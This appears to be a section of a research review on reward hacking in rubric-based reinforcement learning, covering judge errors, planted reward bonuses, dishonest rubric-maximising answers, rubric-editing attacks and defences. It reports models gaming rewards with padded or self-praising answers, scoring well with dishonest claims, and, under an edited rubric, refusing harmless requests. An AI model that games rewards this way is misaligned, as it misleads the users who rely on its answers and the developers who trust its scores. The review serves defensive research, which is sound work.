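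Across all the training runs, the researchers collected 53,447 criteria that the judges had wrongly passed and had GPT-5.4 classify them. In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might pass "tells the patient to stop the drug and call a doctor" when the answer only says to call a doctor. In another 34.6 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29.4 percent it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The judges' prompt already included an instruction to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

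Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known weakness in the reward to see when a model would start to exploit it. Answers got a bonus of 0.5 for having an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, Qwen3 4B learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

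Even a perfect judge wouldn't solve the problem if the rubric had gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of a version trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores. Their three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

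This is probably because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. No people took part in this comparison, so it may not match what patients or doctors would prefer. But LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so a bias against length probably doesn't explain the result.

The aggregation rule can also encourage gaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model trained on a weighted sum of criteria. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

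Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten items, and one item is telling the parent to get urgent care. An answer that leaves this out but adds reminders about fluids and rest scores one point higher. The researchers found the same incentive when they edited an untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

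### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

For some questions, the only honest answer is that the evidence is insufficient. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics would reward that answer. One task required a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based only on documents that reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer that the documents gave no such figure scored 36.

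The full test has 169 questions like this. The researchers prepared a list for each question of claims that an honest answer could and couldn't make. Eleven models wrote rubrics without seeing the list. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside an honest answer. A rubric failed if the designed answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus found that it made claims the list ruled out.

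On the 150 questions given to all eleven models, the share of rubrics that failed ranged from 8 percent (Opus 5) to 26 percent (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36 to 98 percent. No rubric that followed the list of permitted and prohibited claims failed on these 45, so good rubrics are possible for them.

Telling the model to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the 45 hard questions, the failure rate fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

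The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. When three models checked the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33 percent with Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues also didn't train a model on these rubrics. Opus could read each rubric before it answered, whereas a model in training usually has to find a loophole by trial and error.

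A generated rubric can also simply omit a needed check. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which the rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does so but states another fact incorrectly still gets the full reward.

### How a changed rubric changes a model

Someone who can edit only the rubric can also affect the models trained with it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. They used one set of human-labelled choices to validate the rubric and another as the target of an attack. DeepSeek V3 repeatedly rewrote the rubric to correct verdicts labelled as mistakes. Those from the validation set were real mistakes, but those from the target set were actually correct, so "correcting" them could move the judge away from human preferences. The researchers accepted only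 rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out validation examples.

The largest drop was on harmlessness, where Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the target set fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6 to 54.7 percent, even though its accuracy on the validation set rose from 68.6 to 70.6 percent. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points. In blind comparisons, human reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so reading the edited rubrics would probably not have revealed the problem.

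The shift carries over because training on the judge's choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of response the judge chose. Under one edited rubric, not engaging with a request counted as the safest response. The judge then preferred refusals, and the trained model refused harmless requests.

Ding and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on choices made with the original rubric and another on choices made with the edited one. When they trained and tested on the target data, the second copy won 40.2 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7 percent on harmlessness. When they used the harmlessness validation data instead, it won 33.7 percent, even though the judge had passed validation on data of that kind. The edited rubrics used in these runs had lowered the judge's accuracy on the target data by 9.5 and 7.1 points. They didn't report training a model with the rubric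 that caused the 27.9-point drop.

A majority vote of three judges reduced that drop only to 25.7 points. A second validation set didn't reduce it at all, but did cut the 9.5-point drop to 4.3 points. Ordinary tuning did much less harm than a deliberate attack. Tuning the rubric only to the validation data changed target accuracy by between +2.4 and −4.7 points.

### Which defences work?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the most direct comparison of ways to change the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged Qwen3 4B's answers on both.

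| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be fully met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria prevents an answer from making up for missing urgent advice with an easy reminder from the same group. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall score recovered about as much. Shorter answers barely helped. No version of the reward returned the model to its starting level, but training it to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3. The loss also depends on the task, since training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness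 by 16.0 points for creative and other writing.

These results are a reason for caution about splitting compound criteria. Splitting should make it harder for a judge to overlook a missing part, though none of these experiments tested splitting in training. But separate checks also give partial credit, and a model can make up the lost points on other criteria. A developer could have the judge check each part separately and give credit only if both pass.

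The evidence for negative criteria is weak. Mahmoud and colleagues only propose them. The failure clauses in the table are similar, since each names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels credit for a whole group. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8. In training, however, the clauses improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

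Using a separate judge to evaluate the model has stronger support. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the model's answers to other medical questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave for the same questions kept rising, to 72 percent. A developer who saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have kept training a model that was getting worse. In the co-scientist study, the two judges' scores began to diverge around step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

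A separate judge using the same rubric can catch the first judge's mistakes but not the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues found these omissions only by also comparing answers without the rubric. The developer of the strongest model may not have a better judge, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would then have to do this checking.

Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model couldn't always rely on the same shortcut. Removing half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical ones. But scores under ordinary training had peaked at 67.5 and 31.2 percent before declining. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than removing criteria, though a developer needs the separate judge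 to know when scores have peaked.
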